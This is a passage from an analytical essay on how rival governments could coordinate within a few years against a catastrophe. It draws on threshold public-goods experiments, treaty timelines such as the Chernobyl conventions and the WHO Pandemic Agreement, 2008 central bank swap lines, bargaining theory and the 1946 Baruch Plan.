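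Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect, because a player who pushes the group below a known threshold still brings on the whole loss. A player who goes by the average would treat an uncertain loss averaging 15 euros the same as a fixed loss of 15 euros. This holds only if the average stays the same. In Milinski's 2008 game, a lower risk meant a lower average loss, and fewer groups succeeded. Scientific uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be may therefore do little harm to cooperation, but a government that believes the disaster would be mild has a reason to contribute less.

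### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The same reasoning gives a dividing line. Let *L* be the loss, *R* the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, and *k* the net cost to a player of one more unit of effort. If every point in the range is equally likely, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, which is worth *L*/*R* to the player who pays for it. When everyone else does a full share, it pays to do the same only if

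*R* ≤ *L*/*k*.

An expensive chip costs 1 euro and returns 5 cents to its buyer, so *k* is 0.95 and the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The players have a coordination game if the width is below this line and are back in a prisoners' dilemma if it is above.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction on 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

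| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 avoided it for certain, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none was safe; one group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation held when the range was 10 chips wide and collapsed when it was 20 wide, as the theory predicted. But the theory also predicted that players would give nothing once the range was too wide, and many of them still bought the ten cheap chips. Players became less honest as the range widened, increasingly using pledges to coax contributions out of others instead of announcing their own plans.

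In the formula, the tolerable range of uncertainty grows with the loss, so such results don't support the common reading that a threshold must always be known to within a few percent before anyone will cooperate. If missing the threshold had cost each player 95 euros instead of 15, even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. *L* is enormous for a danger that could destroy the countries involved, so fear of it might make them cooperate even if nobody knew the threshold very precisely. But the benefit to a government of acting depends on how far its own effort changes the odds. If it thinks its effort would cut the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, it may see little reason to make large sacrifices. Neither experiment varied the size of the loss in this way, so these points about larger losses are inferred from the theory.

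Experimenters also usually tell players that every value in the range is equally likely, but nobody would know the probabilities for a new danger. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* compared this kind of uncertainty with ambiguity, in which players do not know the probabilities. All groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and groups did worst under ambiguity. Wishful thinking may make cooperation harder still. In older experiments on shared resources, reviewed in *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), people who were less sure how much of a resource existed tended to overestimate it and take too much.

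### A warning halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced the same uncertainty throughout. In reality, research or a warning event may reduce the uncertainty after countries have settled into cooperating too little. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a group can recover from such a start. Their 240 participants played a ten-round game in groups of six, with 40 dollars each, and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold.

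In one treatment, everyone knew the threshold was 120 dollars. In the other three, it could be anything from 0 to 240 dollars. In two of these, a surprise message before round six narrowed the range, to 84–156 dollars in one and 108–132 dollars in the other. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an uncertain threshold and no message. It was 38% when the message gave the wider range and 61% when it gave the narrower one.

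The narrow warning clearly made people give more. In the second half of the game, those groups gave as much as groups that had known the threshold all along. The chance of safety rose from 42% to 61%, but the increase was not statistically significant with only ten groups per treatment. The researchers think a larger sample would have confirmed it. More worryingly, most groups aimed for about 20 dollars per player, which matched the middle of the range and left roughly an even chance of disaster. They would have been completely safe if every player had given 22 dollars, but only two of the ten groups reached the required total of 132 dollars.

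The 42% for groups without a warning looks much better than Barrett and Dannenberg's results with a wide range, and Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less harm when a game has several rounds. But some of the difference comes from the thresholds that were possible in each game. If the threshold can be as low as zero, a group that raises about 101 dollars out of a possible 240 has a 42% chance of safety. In the poker-chip game, a group that raised 100 chips had no chance. We therefore can't tell from these two experiments how much repetition helps.

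A real warning might also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone and colleagues did not test this, because their messages narrowed the range of possible thresholds without moving its midpoint. They say that such news might make groups perform worse under pressure or spur them to act, and that only further experiments can settle which. A few years' notice of a catastrophe would be this kind of warning, so laboratory evidence is most limited for the case where it would be most useful. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings tend to come late, when there may be few options left besides adapting to the damage.

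### Unequal players and distant rewards

Countries also disagree about who should pay. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave 240 students the game with a target of 120 euros and a 50% chance of losing everything if they missed it. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took 2 euros per round from each player. In the other half, it took 4 euros per round from three players, leaving them with 28 euros, and nothing from the other three, who kept 40. Players in some groups could also announce twice how much they intended to give.

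Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. Nobody had to keep a promise, but most people roughly did. The samples are too small for the exact numbers to be reliable, and the rise from two unequal groups to six would be only weak evidence by itself.

Rich players' early contributions seem to have mattered a great deal. In the first free round, rich members of successful groups gave 3.17 euros on average, compared with 2.06 in groups that failed. The poor did not make up for rich players who held back. In a later questionnaire, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more. Governments with a few years to act could lose many months arguing over whether richer countries should pay more, and a large early payment from the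 richest of them is probably the quickest way to end the argument.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about players' mood and expectations improved results, including in culturally mixed groups. Committed free riders ignored the messages, and the gain came from cooperative players who kept going when their group had fallen behind. Negotiators with little time may therefore do better to encourage willing states than to try to persuade unwilling ones.

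The timing of the reward matters too. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a game in which groups of six earned an extra 45 euros per member if they collected 120 euros. Some groups would receive the money the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the experimenters would instead spend it on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later. None of the 11 groups in the oak-tree version reached the target, although one came within 4 euros. A delay of seven weeks reduced cooperation much less.

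The oak trees changed two things at once, since the benefit came later and went to other people. Jochem Marotzke, a climate scientist who worked on the study, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that people who make the effort must also get a short-term material benefit, such as income from exporting climate-friendly technology. For a catastrophe only a few years away, the problem should be milder because most of the people who make the effort would live to see the benefit. But a minister who expects to leave office in 18 months may still lose political support over a programme and get none of the credit.

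### Students and states

Students playing for 20 euros may be a poor guide to how governments would act. A student who misjudges the game loses only a small sum. Governments have experts, allies, lawyers and years of experience with each other. They can also sign treaties, pay reluctant partners and punish defectors, none of which the players could do. Jacquet notes that her own groups were probably less cooperative because they were anonymous and had no punishments or rewards.

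The experimenters can reply that they left these things out on purpose. If groups fail when danger is their only reason to cooperate, then countries in the same position will need something more, such as the trade restrictions that helped to protect the ozone layer. The small stakes are not decisive either, because the dividing line depends on the ratio between the loss and the cost of effort, which stays the same if both are multiplied by a billion. Barrett and Dannenberg also predicted from theory that behaviour would change between a range of 10 chips and one of 20. That prediction could easily have failed, but the experiment confirmed it.

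A less obvious difference is that ministers act for other people. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, each with a representative who played on its behalf. In the first game, 33% of these groups reached the target, compared with 60% of groups in which six individuals played for themselves. The computer had picked the first representatives at random, so the role itself seems to have made them contribute less. Voters then tended to re-elect the representatives who had contributed least.

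Over three games, fair players learned to make up for what selfish players withheld, and the success rate across all versions of the game rose from 40% to 67%. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish strategy extortion because it makes it worthwhile for the others to pay more. But governments facing a sudden global danger may get only one attempt, so the result of the first game is more relevant to them.

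Real countries also differ greatly in size, whereas most of these experiments used six or ten similar players. The experiments are therefore probably too pessimistic about dangers that a few powers can control, since each of those powers can change the odds substantially on its own. They may be too optimistic about tasks that need nearly every state. When 18 individuals played together, only 33% of groups succeeded in the first round of play, and their fair members never learned to cover the shortfall reliably.

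Climate diplomacy fits the laboratory pattern fairly well. Hurlstone and colleagues note that countries have agreed on a goal, pledged less than it requires, and seem likely to deliver less than they pledged, as groups in the experiments do when they don't know the threshold. But governments could behave this way for many other reasons, including oil lobbies and voters' dislike of fuel taxes, so the resemblance is only a weak test of the experiments. It seems reasonable to trust the experiments on which conditions help or harm cooperation but to ignore their exact success rates, which vary from half to nearly nine-tenths even among students playing almost the same game.

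### When nobody knows how much time is left

People may also know how to prevent a disaster but not when it will strike. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) kept the target of 120 but made the length of the game uncertain for some groups. One set of groups knew they had ten rounds. A second set knew that the game could end after round eight or any later round, with a one-in-three chance each time. For a third set, it could end after round six or any later round, with a one-in-five chance each time. All three versions averaged ten rounds, and the players knew this. A group that paced itself to reach the target in round ten would have run out of time in more than half of the uncertain games.

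Players sensibly gave more in the early rounds when the ending was less certain. More than 65% of the groups with a fixed ending succeeded, and groups with mild uncertainty did about as well. Groups with high uncertainty did worse because safety required still larger early payments, which members hesitated to make without knowing that others would match them. Contributions also became less equal, with more players giving well above or well below a fair share. In the groups that succeeded under uncertainty, players tended to give more after the others had given more.

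An unknown date therefore has a different effect from an unknown threshold, because it gives people a reason to start early. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, a mathematical treatment of the same kind of game, reaches the conclusion in its title. This is encouraging for preparing against a danger such as the next pandemic, if governments can agree roughly how much vaccine capacity they need and only the date is unknown. They should begin at once and make their first contributions large and visible. Dividing the effort into many steps also helps. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, found in a model that being able to contribute over several rounds matters most when the risk is intermediate, and is especially valuable in larger groups. Monthly reports would give governments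 36 rounds in three years, compared with two or three from annual summits.

The outlook is worse if the danger comes from something countries themselves are doing. Nobody then knows when the catastrophe would happen, because nobody knows the threshold beyond which the activity is no longer safe. Each further step gives the country that takes it the full gain and adds a little to everyone's risk. Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at 100 times what it would gain from one more step. Fear alone will stop it only if it believes the step adds more than one percentage point to the risk. Several rivals could each take steps they sincerely consider safer than that and together reach the threshold within a few years.

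Better forecasts would help, but they may not become precise enough in time. Governments could also set themselves a nearer target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski's group in which players had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. Contributions rose as that deadline approached, and groups became modestly more likely to reach the final target. However, players lost money if they missed the intermediate target. Missing a date that governments set themselves would carry no automatic penalty, so they would have to create one.

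## Reaching agreement in months instead of decades

Governments that want to bind one another to a plan usually write a treaty, which takes six steps. They give somebody a mandate to negotiate, delegates write a text, and a conference adopts it, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. States then sign to show that they intend to join. Later they ratify the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, and many governments need a vote in parliament to do this. Finally, the treaty enters into force.

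### How long the steps take

The best figures come from trade, because countries have concluded so many similar trade pacts. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009. Negotiators took 28 months on average from the announcement that talks would start to the announcement of a deal. Countries often signed weeks or months later, partly because lawyers still had to turn the deal into a contract. The average covers only talks that led to a signed agreement.

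Trade talks took longer when they had more parties and when the parties came from different regions. Moser and Rose estimated the rate at which unfinished talks end in a deal. Doubling the number of parties cut that rate by about 36%, and including more than one region cut it by half. If the pattern holds for larger groups, 16 countries from several regions would reach a deal at about an eighth of the rate of two countries from the same region. Global trade rounds also took longer as more countries joined. The 1947 round took six months with 23 participants, the Kennedy Round of the 1960s took 37 months with 62, and the Uruguay Round took 91 months with 123. The agenda also grew over those decades, from tariffs on goods to services and patents, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay.

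How much a deal demands also affects how quickly countries agree to it. In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and found that democracies finished faster than autocracies, perhaps because their leaders wanted a result before the next election. But democratic leaders became reluctant once a pact required new commitments on 19% or more of the provisions in their usual agreements. Differences between the countries' opening positions affected whether they started talks at all, but not how long the talks lasted.

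That last finding suggests the trade figures are optimistic for a global danger, because governments would have to negotiate with rivals they would never have chosen as trade partners. On the other hand, trade negotiators have less reason to hurry than governments trying to prevent a catastrophe. The figures are probably a better guide to what lengthens talks than to how many months an emergency treaty would need.

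Ratification can take longer than the talks. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) examined such delays in 61 environmental treaties that European countries had joined since 1972. She points out that these treaties often require economic sacrifices, and that the local authorities who must carry them out usually had no part in the talks. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention took 21 months to go from adoption to entry into force, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took 12 years. With only a few years to act, even the shorter delay would use up much of the available time.

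### Two conventions after Chernobyl

Governments can agree much faster after a warning event. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government waited nearly three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. In May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on sending help. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and had both texts ready by 15 August.

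After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, a special conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency spent three days discussing two draft conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing assistance. On 26 September, 94 delegations adopted both by consensus, and 50 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed at once. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

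The IAEA already had 113 members, including the leading states of both Cold War blocs, so governments did not have to found an organisation or argue about who should host the talks. In 1984 it had also published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to write. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*, these guidelines served as the basis for the notification convention. Much of the drafting had therefore been done two years before the reactor exploded.

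The convention also required very little of states. A state must notify others of an accident "forthwith", but only if radiation is likely to cross a border and to matter for another country's safety. It may ask them to keep the details confidential. States did not have to close reactors or admit inspectors. Several countries wanted the duty to cover nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to emergency measures outside a plant. The conference passed such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The five nuclear-weapon states separately promised to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. Hans Blix, the agency's head, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

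The early entry into force is less impressive than it looks, because the treaty needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signing if its own law allowed that. The United States did not ratify until 1988. In the first months, entry into force mattered less than a promise by representatives of most countries with working nuclear power plants to observe the notification rules voluntarily until they took effect.

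It is also unclear how much the convention would have helped in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to understand how large the accident was, and a duty to report would not have fixed that. Blix replied that an obligation differs from a guideline, which is true but only a modest point in the convention's favor. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until June 1994, eight years after the accident. That treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Chernobyl is good evidence that governments can agree within months on measures that require little of them, but poor evidence that they can agree as quickly on demanding ones.

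### The pandemic treaty that nobody can sign yet

COVID-19 was a far larger shock, but the treaty it prompted took much longer. At a special session that ended on 1 December 2021, WHO's member states decided to negotiate a treaty. They held 13 formal rounds of talks, missed a first deadline in May 2024, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. This was quick by WHO's standards. Habibi and Phelan (2025) note in *Building the Ship while Sailing* that the tobacco convention took nearly a decade.

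| Step | Chernobyl notification convention | WHO Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | May 1986 | December 2021 |
| Text finished | August 1986 | April 2025, without the annex |
| Adoption | 26 September 1986 | 20 May 2025 |
| Opening for signature | 26 September 1986 | After adoption of the annex, now planned for May 2027 |
| States that must consent | 3 | 60 |
| Entry into force | 27 October 1986 | 30 days after the 60th ratification |

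States cannot sign the agreement until the assembly also adopts an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" (WHO, 2025). The annex is supposed to settle what countries must share when they find a dangerous virus, and what they get in return.

In the exchange, a country that detects a new virus provides samples and the virus's genetic sequence, and companies use them to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. Governments have agreed that participating manufacturers will set aside 20% of what they produce in a pandemic emergency for WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at cost. They have not agreed on when a company becomes bound to do this. Developing countries want companies to sign a contract before they see the data, while the European Union and other wealthy countries don't want a full contract to be a condition of access.

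Developing countries base their position on what happened during COVID. Seven months after vaccination began, about 80% of doses had gone to high-income countries and 1% to low-income ones (Lambert, 2026, *Pandemic treaty negotiations are at an impasse*). A country that has already handed over a virus has nothing left to bargain with. If WHO asks a company for a contract five years later, the company can refuse, says Sangeeta Shashikant, a lawyer with the Third World Network, which advises developing countries (KBIA, 2026, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*). The African countries therefore propose a "federated" system in which samples and data stay under the control of the country or region that supplied them. Pakistan's delegate added that such a system could be faster, because countries would share quickly once they could see what they would get in return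 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Wealthy countries argue that open databases speed up research. Chinese scientists put the genome of the COVID virus in a public database in early January 2020, which is part of the reason vaccines came so soon. Researchers also need to combine a virus's sequence with other data, such as data on human proteins, and this is harder if the sequence is in a closed database. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) also sets out the objection that requiring full contracts from the first stage of research would be a heavy burden on small companies and could drive users to get their data elsewhere. In the Daily Tribune's *Final talks on pandemic treaty begins* (2026), WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, said that some countries also doubt that drug companies would take part without an assured return.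 The EU proposes a "hybrid" system that would keep existing open databases and offer several routes of access.

COVID-19 supports both arguments, because open data sped up the vaccines, but the countries that shared data did not get a fair share of the doses. The two proposals are also closer than the speeches suggest. Both include binding contracts, a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and permanent labels that trace each sample and sequence to its origin.

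James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring companies to sign a contract before selling the resulting product in a country. This would keep research fast. But a company may not mind losing the right to sell in a poor country, so the condition would probably work only if rich countries imposed it too.

WHO's members meant to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on 22 May they gave themselves another year. After the September talks, a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Negotiators reported significant progress after a two-week round in November (Boursorama, 2026, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*), and three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. If the assembly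 adopts the annex in May 2027, 65 months will have passed between the mandate and the first possible signature. Sixty countries must then ratify, which could take years (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*).

The drafters of 1986 and of 2025 both put off the hardest question. In 1986 they let the easy part take effect first, while WHO's members held back the whole agreement until they could settle an annex on the postponed question. Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* that the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was holding the agreement hostage. For developing countries the link is probably worth the delay, since wealthy countries would have less reason to settle the annex if the rest of the agreement were already in force.

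The 2025 resolution urges states to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic comes first. Most nuclear states made a similar promise after Chernobyl, but only to give warning. It is much harder to believe that states would keep a voluntary promise to give away scarce vaccine while their own voters are still waiting for it.

### Central banks and the G20 in 2008 and 2009

Some of the fastest coordination on record involved no treaty. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, banks around the world stopped trusting one another. Many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to pay for long-term American investments, and lenders would no longer renew the loans. Only the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, could create the dollars they needed.

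During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve supplied dollars to other central banks through swap lines, the first of which it had set up in December 2007. In a swap, the Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars for an equal value of that bank's currency. Both promise to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a fixed date, and the foreign central bank pays interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks and bears the loss if they fail to repay, so the Federal Reserve took little risk. It expanded the swap lines three days after Lehman failed in September 2008, removed the limits on how much its largest partners could draw in mid-October, and had lines with 14 central banks by the end of that month. In December 2008, foreign central banks owed it more than $580 billion.

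On 8 October, 23 days after Lehman's failure, six central banks announced interest rate cuts together, most of them by half a percentage point. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit in Washington in November. They met again in London on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman's failure, and announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, mostly through the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

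Central bankers could act within days because their legislatures had given them the necessary powers long before. There were also few of them, they knew each other well, and they had selfish reasons to help. A shortage of dollars in Europe was pushing up borrowing costs in the United States too, so the Federal Reserve protected its own economy by lending abroad. Supplying dollars was a best-shot task, and the Federal Reserve, the one actor capable of it, stood to gain more than it would cost.

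Governments were worse at keeping promises that went against their short-term interests. In Washington, the leaders had pledged not to raise new trade barriers, but by March 2009 World Bank economists had counted 17 G20 members that had restricted trade since the crisis began. Some of the money announced in London was not new. IMF members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies a larger share of the votes, but the change did not take effect until January 2016 because the US Congress was slow to approve it.

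The Federal Reserve also chose which countries got swap lines. It gave them to Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, but not to several other emerging economies that wanted them. A small group acting informally can move very fast, but countries outside it have no right to the help it provides.

### Why a long future can delay a deal

The political scientist James Fearon offered an explanation for some of these differences in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his account, governments first bargain over the terms of a deal, and then each must resist the temptation to break it. A long future makes a deal easier to keep, because a government that cheats today loses many years of cooperation. But if the terms will apply for many years, each side also has more reason to hold out for better ones.

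A small example shows the size of both effects. Suppose that two governments each prefer their own version of a deal, which they expect to last 20 years. Getting its own version is worth 1 unit a month to each, or 240 in all, and every month without a deal costs each of them 10. Waiting another month pays only if the chance that the other side gives way in that month is greater than 10/240, or about 4%. In the stable outcome of this game, which theorists call a war of attrition, each side gives way at exactly that rate. The average delay is then

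value of better terms ÷ (2 × monthly cost of waiting) = 240 ÷ (2 × 10) = 12 months.

The holdout can last much longer than average. There is a 22% chance that both are still holding out after 18 months, which is all the time the invented schedule at the start allows for agreement.

Whether two governments keep a deal depends on how much each could gain by cheating and how long each expects the deal to stay useful. Suppose one secret breach would gain a government 150 units of benefit but end a deal worth 10 units a month. Cheating then benefits the government only if it expects the deal to stay useful for less than 15 more months. If both governments expect it to stay useful for 20 years, either would lose far more than it gained by cheating.

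A short window may mean that the deal itself is short-lived, such as an emergency measure that both sides expect to need for only 12 months. In the example, better terms are then worth only 12, and the average delay falls to about 18 days. But the deal no longer passes the test for enforcement, so one side must hold collateral, as the Federal Reserve did with other countries' currencies.

Alternatively, the deal may need to start soon but last a long time. If each month of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 3,000, waiting adds 30 a month to each side's expected losses. The average delay drops from 12 months to 3, and both sides have as much reason to keep the deal as before. In theory, this is the best situation for negotiators.

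In practice, to agree quickly, the parties have to believe that delay will do them extra harm, and that harm has to fall on them about equally. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, so one more month without the annex seems to do almost no harm, while its terms may govern the supply of vaccines for decades. Fearon's argument implies that talks will be long in such a case, which would help explain why some delegates saw no reason to rush. If one side fears the danger much less than the other, it can also wait longer, and may use the other side's fear to get better terms.

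A deadline can make up for some of the missing urgency. Lechner and Wüthrich cite bargaining experiments in which formal deadlines brought people to agreement sooner. But WHO's members missed their deadlines in 2024 and 2026 and extended the talks each time, with no consequences for any delegation.

The theory also implies that governments bargain hard only over promises they expect to keep. Diplomats settled the Chernobyl conventions within weeks partly because the exact wording mattered little. The long fight over pathogen contracts is encouraging in one respect, since it suggests that both sides think the contracts would bind them. This part of the theory is hard to test, though, because drug companies' lobbying or mistrust could also make talks long and bitter.

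### Shortcuts and their costs

Governments with little time can shorten several of the steps, but each shortcut has a price.

Under provisional application, states start to carry out a treaty before it enters into force. The Chernobyl notification convention allowed this. The world's main trade agreement, the GATT, operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. However, a state can usually end provisional application at short notice, and a government can't begin anything that still needs new laws or money from its parliament. The method therefore suits inspections or data sharing better than a large building programme.

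In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents often avoid the vote with an executive agreement, which they conclude on their own authority or under existing law. This can save a year or more, but a later president can undo the commitment just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, and Donald Trump has since taken the country out of it twice. An executive agreement may be enough for a danger that will pass within one presidential term, but it is a weak basis for restraint that has to last for decades.

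A few states can also write the text and invite others to join later, as the three powers behind the 1963 nuclear test ban did. Judging by the trade figures, four countries would finish negotiating at more than twice the rate of sixteen. But the countries invited later may refuse terms they had no part in writing, and a weakest-link task eventually needs all of them. Small deals can also compete with a larger one. The United States, which has left WHO, now offers countries health aid in return for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares these bilateral deals to termites in the house WHO's members are trying to build.

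Governments can skip ratification where an international body already has the power to bind members that do not object, as WHO does with its health regulations. The 2024 amendments to those regulations took effect less than 16 months after they were adopted. States can still opt out, and the method works only if governments gave the body this power before the danger appeared.

Fearon's argument suggests another shortcut, an interim deal that expires after two or three years. Each side has less reason to hold out for better terms because the terms matter for less time. But the parties also have less reason to keep the deal, especially near its end, and they must negotiate again while the danger remains. The lapse of the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period shows how renegotiation can go wrong.

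Writing the text in advance takes the least effort. The 1984 guidelines were not binding and drew little attention when they appeared, but they probably saved the negotiators months in 1986. Officials could prepare similar drafts for other dangers, including the parts that countries fight over, such as who pays and who gets the first doses. Those parts may be easier to settle early, while no government knows whether the next outbreak will start in its territory. But the delay over the pandemic annex suggests that early agreement isn't assured, because countries already know which of them have vaccine factories.

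## Getting rivals to hold back and checking that they do

A well-prepared treaty text is little help when the signatories are rivals who must restrain themselves. Neither can see everything the other does, and each fears being the only one to comply, since a rival that cheats may win a war. Rivals therefore can't agree until they find a way to check on each other, which makes mutual restraint the hardest kind of task to arrange in a few years.

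How much checking they need depends on how soon a breach would pay off. Suppose a cheat gains an advantage that nobody can undo after *b* months. If the other side needs *s* months to notice the breach and *r* months to respond, it can safely hold back only if

*s* + *r* < *b*.

A secret weapons programme might take 24 months, and the other side might need 12 months to catch up once it notices. If it notices after six months, it has six months to spare, but if it notices after 15, it catches up three months too late. A government could shorten its catch-up time, *r*, by keeping its own laboratories and factories ready, but its rival may see this as preparation to cheat.

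Governments can watch each other from outside with satellites, earthquake detectors and aircraft that sample the air. To check anything else, they have to send inspectors, who need the other side's permission. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Sometimes no arrangement can reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing too much to a potential attacker, and longer negotiations won't produce one.

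### The atomic bomb in 1946

In January 1946, five months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world could control atomic energy. Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) is dated 17 March, so the work took ten weeks.

The consultants who drafted the report, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, concluded that inspection alone could never give security against atomic war, as HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* recounts. The same uranium can be used in a power station or a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The report instead proposed an international authority that would own every uranium mine, refinery and plant making bomb material. The authority would supply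 fuel to national power stations and inspect them. Any uranium mine in national hands would then be a breach, whatever its purpose.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The report had avoided discussing punishment so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would simply ban atomic weapons. Each government rejected the order of steps that the other wanted.

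| | American plan | Soviet counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | All countries accept international control of mines and plants | All countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs once control is working | Governments settle the details of control |
| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union, which would open its territory and stop its own work while America still had bombs | The United States, which would disarm without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing |

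Under the American plan, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission would also decide when each stage was complete, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows. On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could expect to lose most later votes by a similar margin. But it could still block the plan in the Security Council, so the plan was never adopted.

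Rivals who cannot agree on who goes first can sometimes split a bargain into small steps, so that neither risks much at any moment. That was difficult in 1946. The United States had about nine bombs, so giving up three would have been a large sacrifice, and it could not give up its knowledge of how to build more. For the Soviet Union, even an early step such as showing foreigners where its uranium was would have revealed targets to American bomber crews.

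Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. That November, Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, after American delegates had attacked it for lacking any. The Wilson Center's commentary treats this mainly as an effort to deny America a political advantage, though it might look like a concession that Washington should have explored. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but he was speaking with hindsight.

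Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. The United States went on making bombs during the talks and tested two in the Pacific in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. Barton Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. In a study excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that radical plans for international control can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that the support is fleeting and that secrecy and muddled policymaking weaken it.

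Bernstein's view seems closest to the truth, and it could be right even if Stalin was insincere. The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule. A deal was also harder to reach because each month of talks brought the Soviet bomb closer, so delay hurt only the United States. In Fearon's theory of bargaining, two sides settle quickly if delay hurts both.

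The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech. After that, it was too late to prevent a second nuclear power, though not to prevent nuclear war. American intelligence had thought 1953 more likely, so Washington believed it had more time. The opportunity was lost because neither side would move first, not because diplomacy was slow. The committee had finished its report in ten weeks and the UN commission voted within seven months, which left more than two and a half years to reach an agreement.

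### Three inspections or seven

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and were testing them above ground. An American test in the Pacific in March 1954 was almost twice as powerful as planned, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union proposed an end to testing in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that the West was bound to reject.

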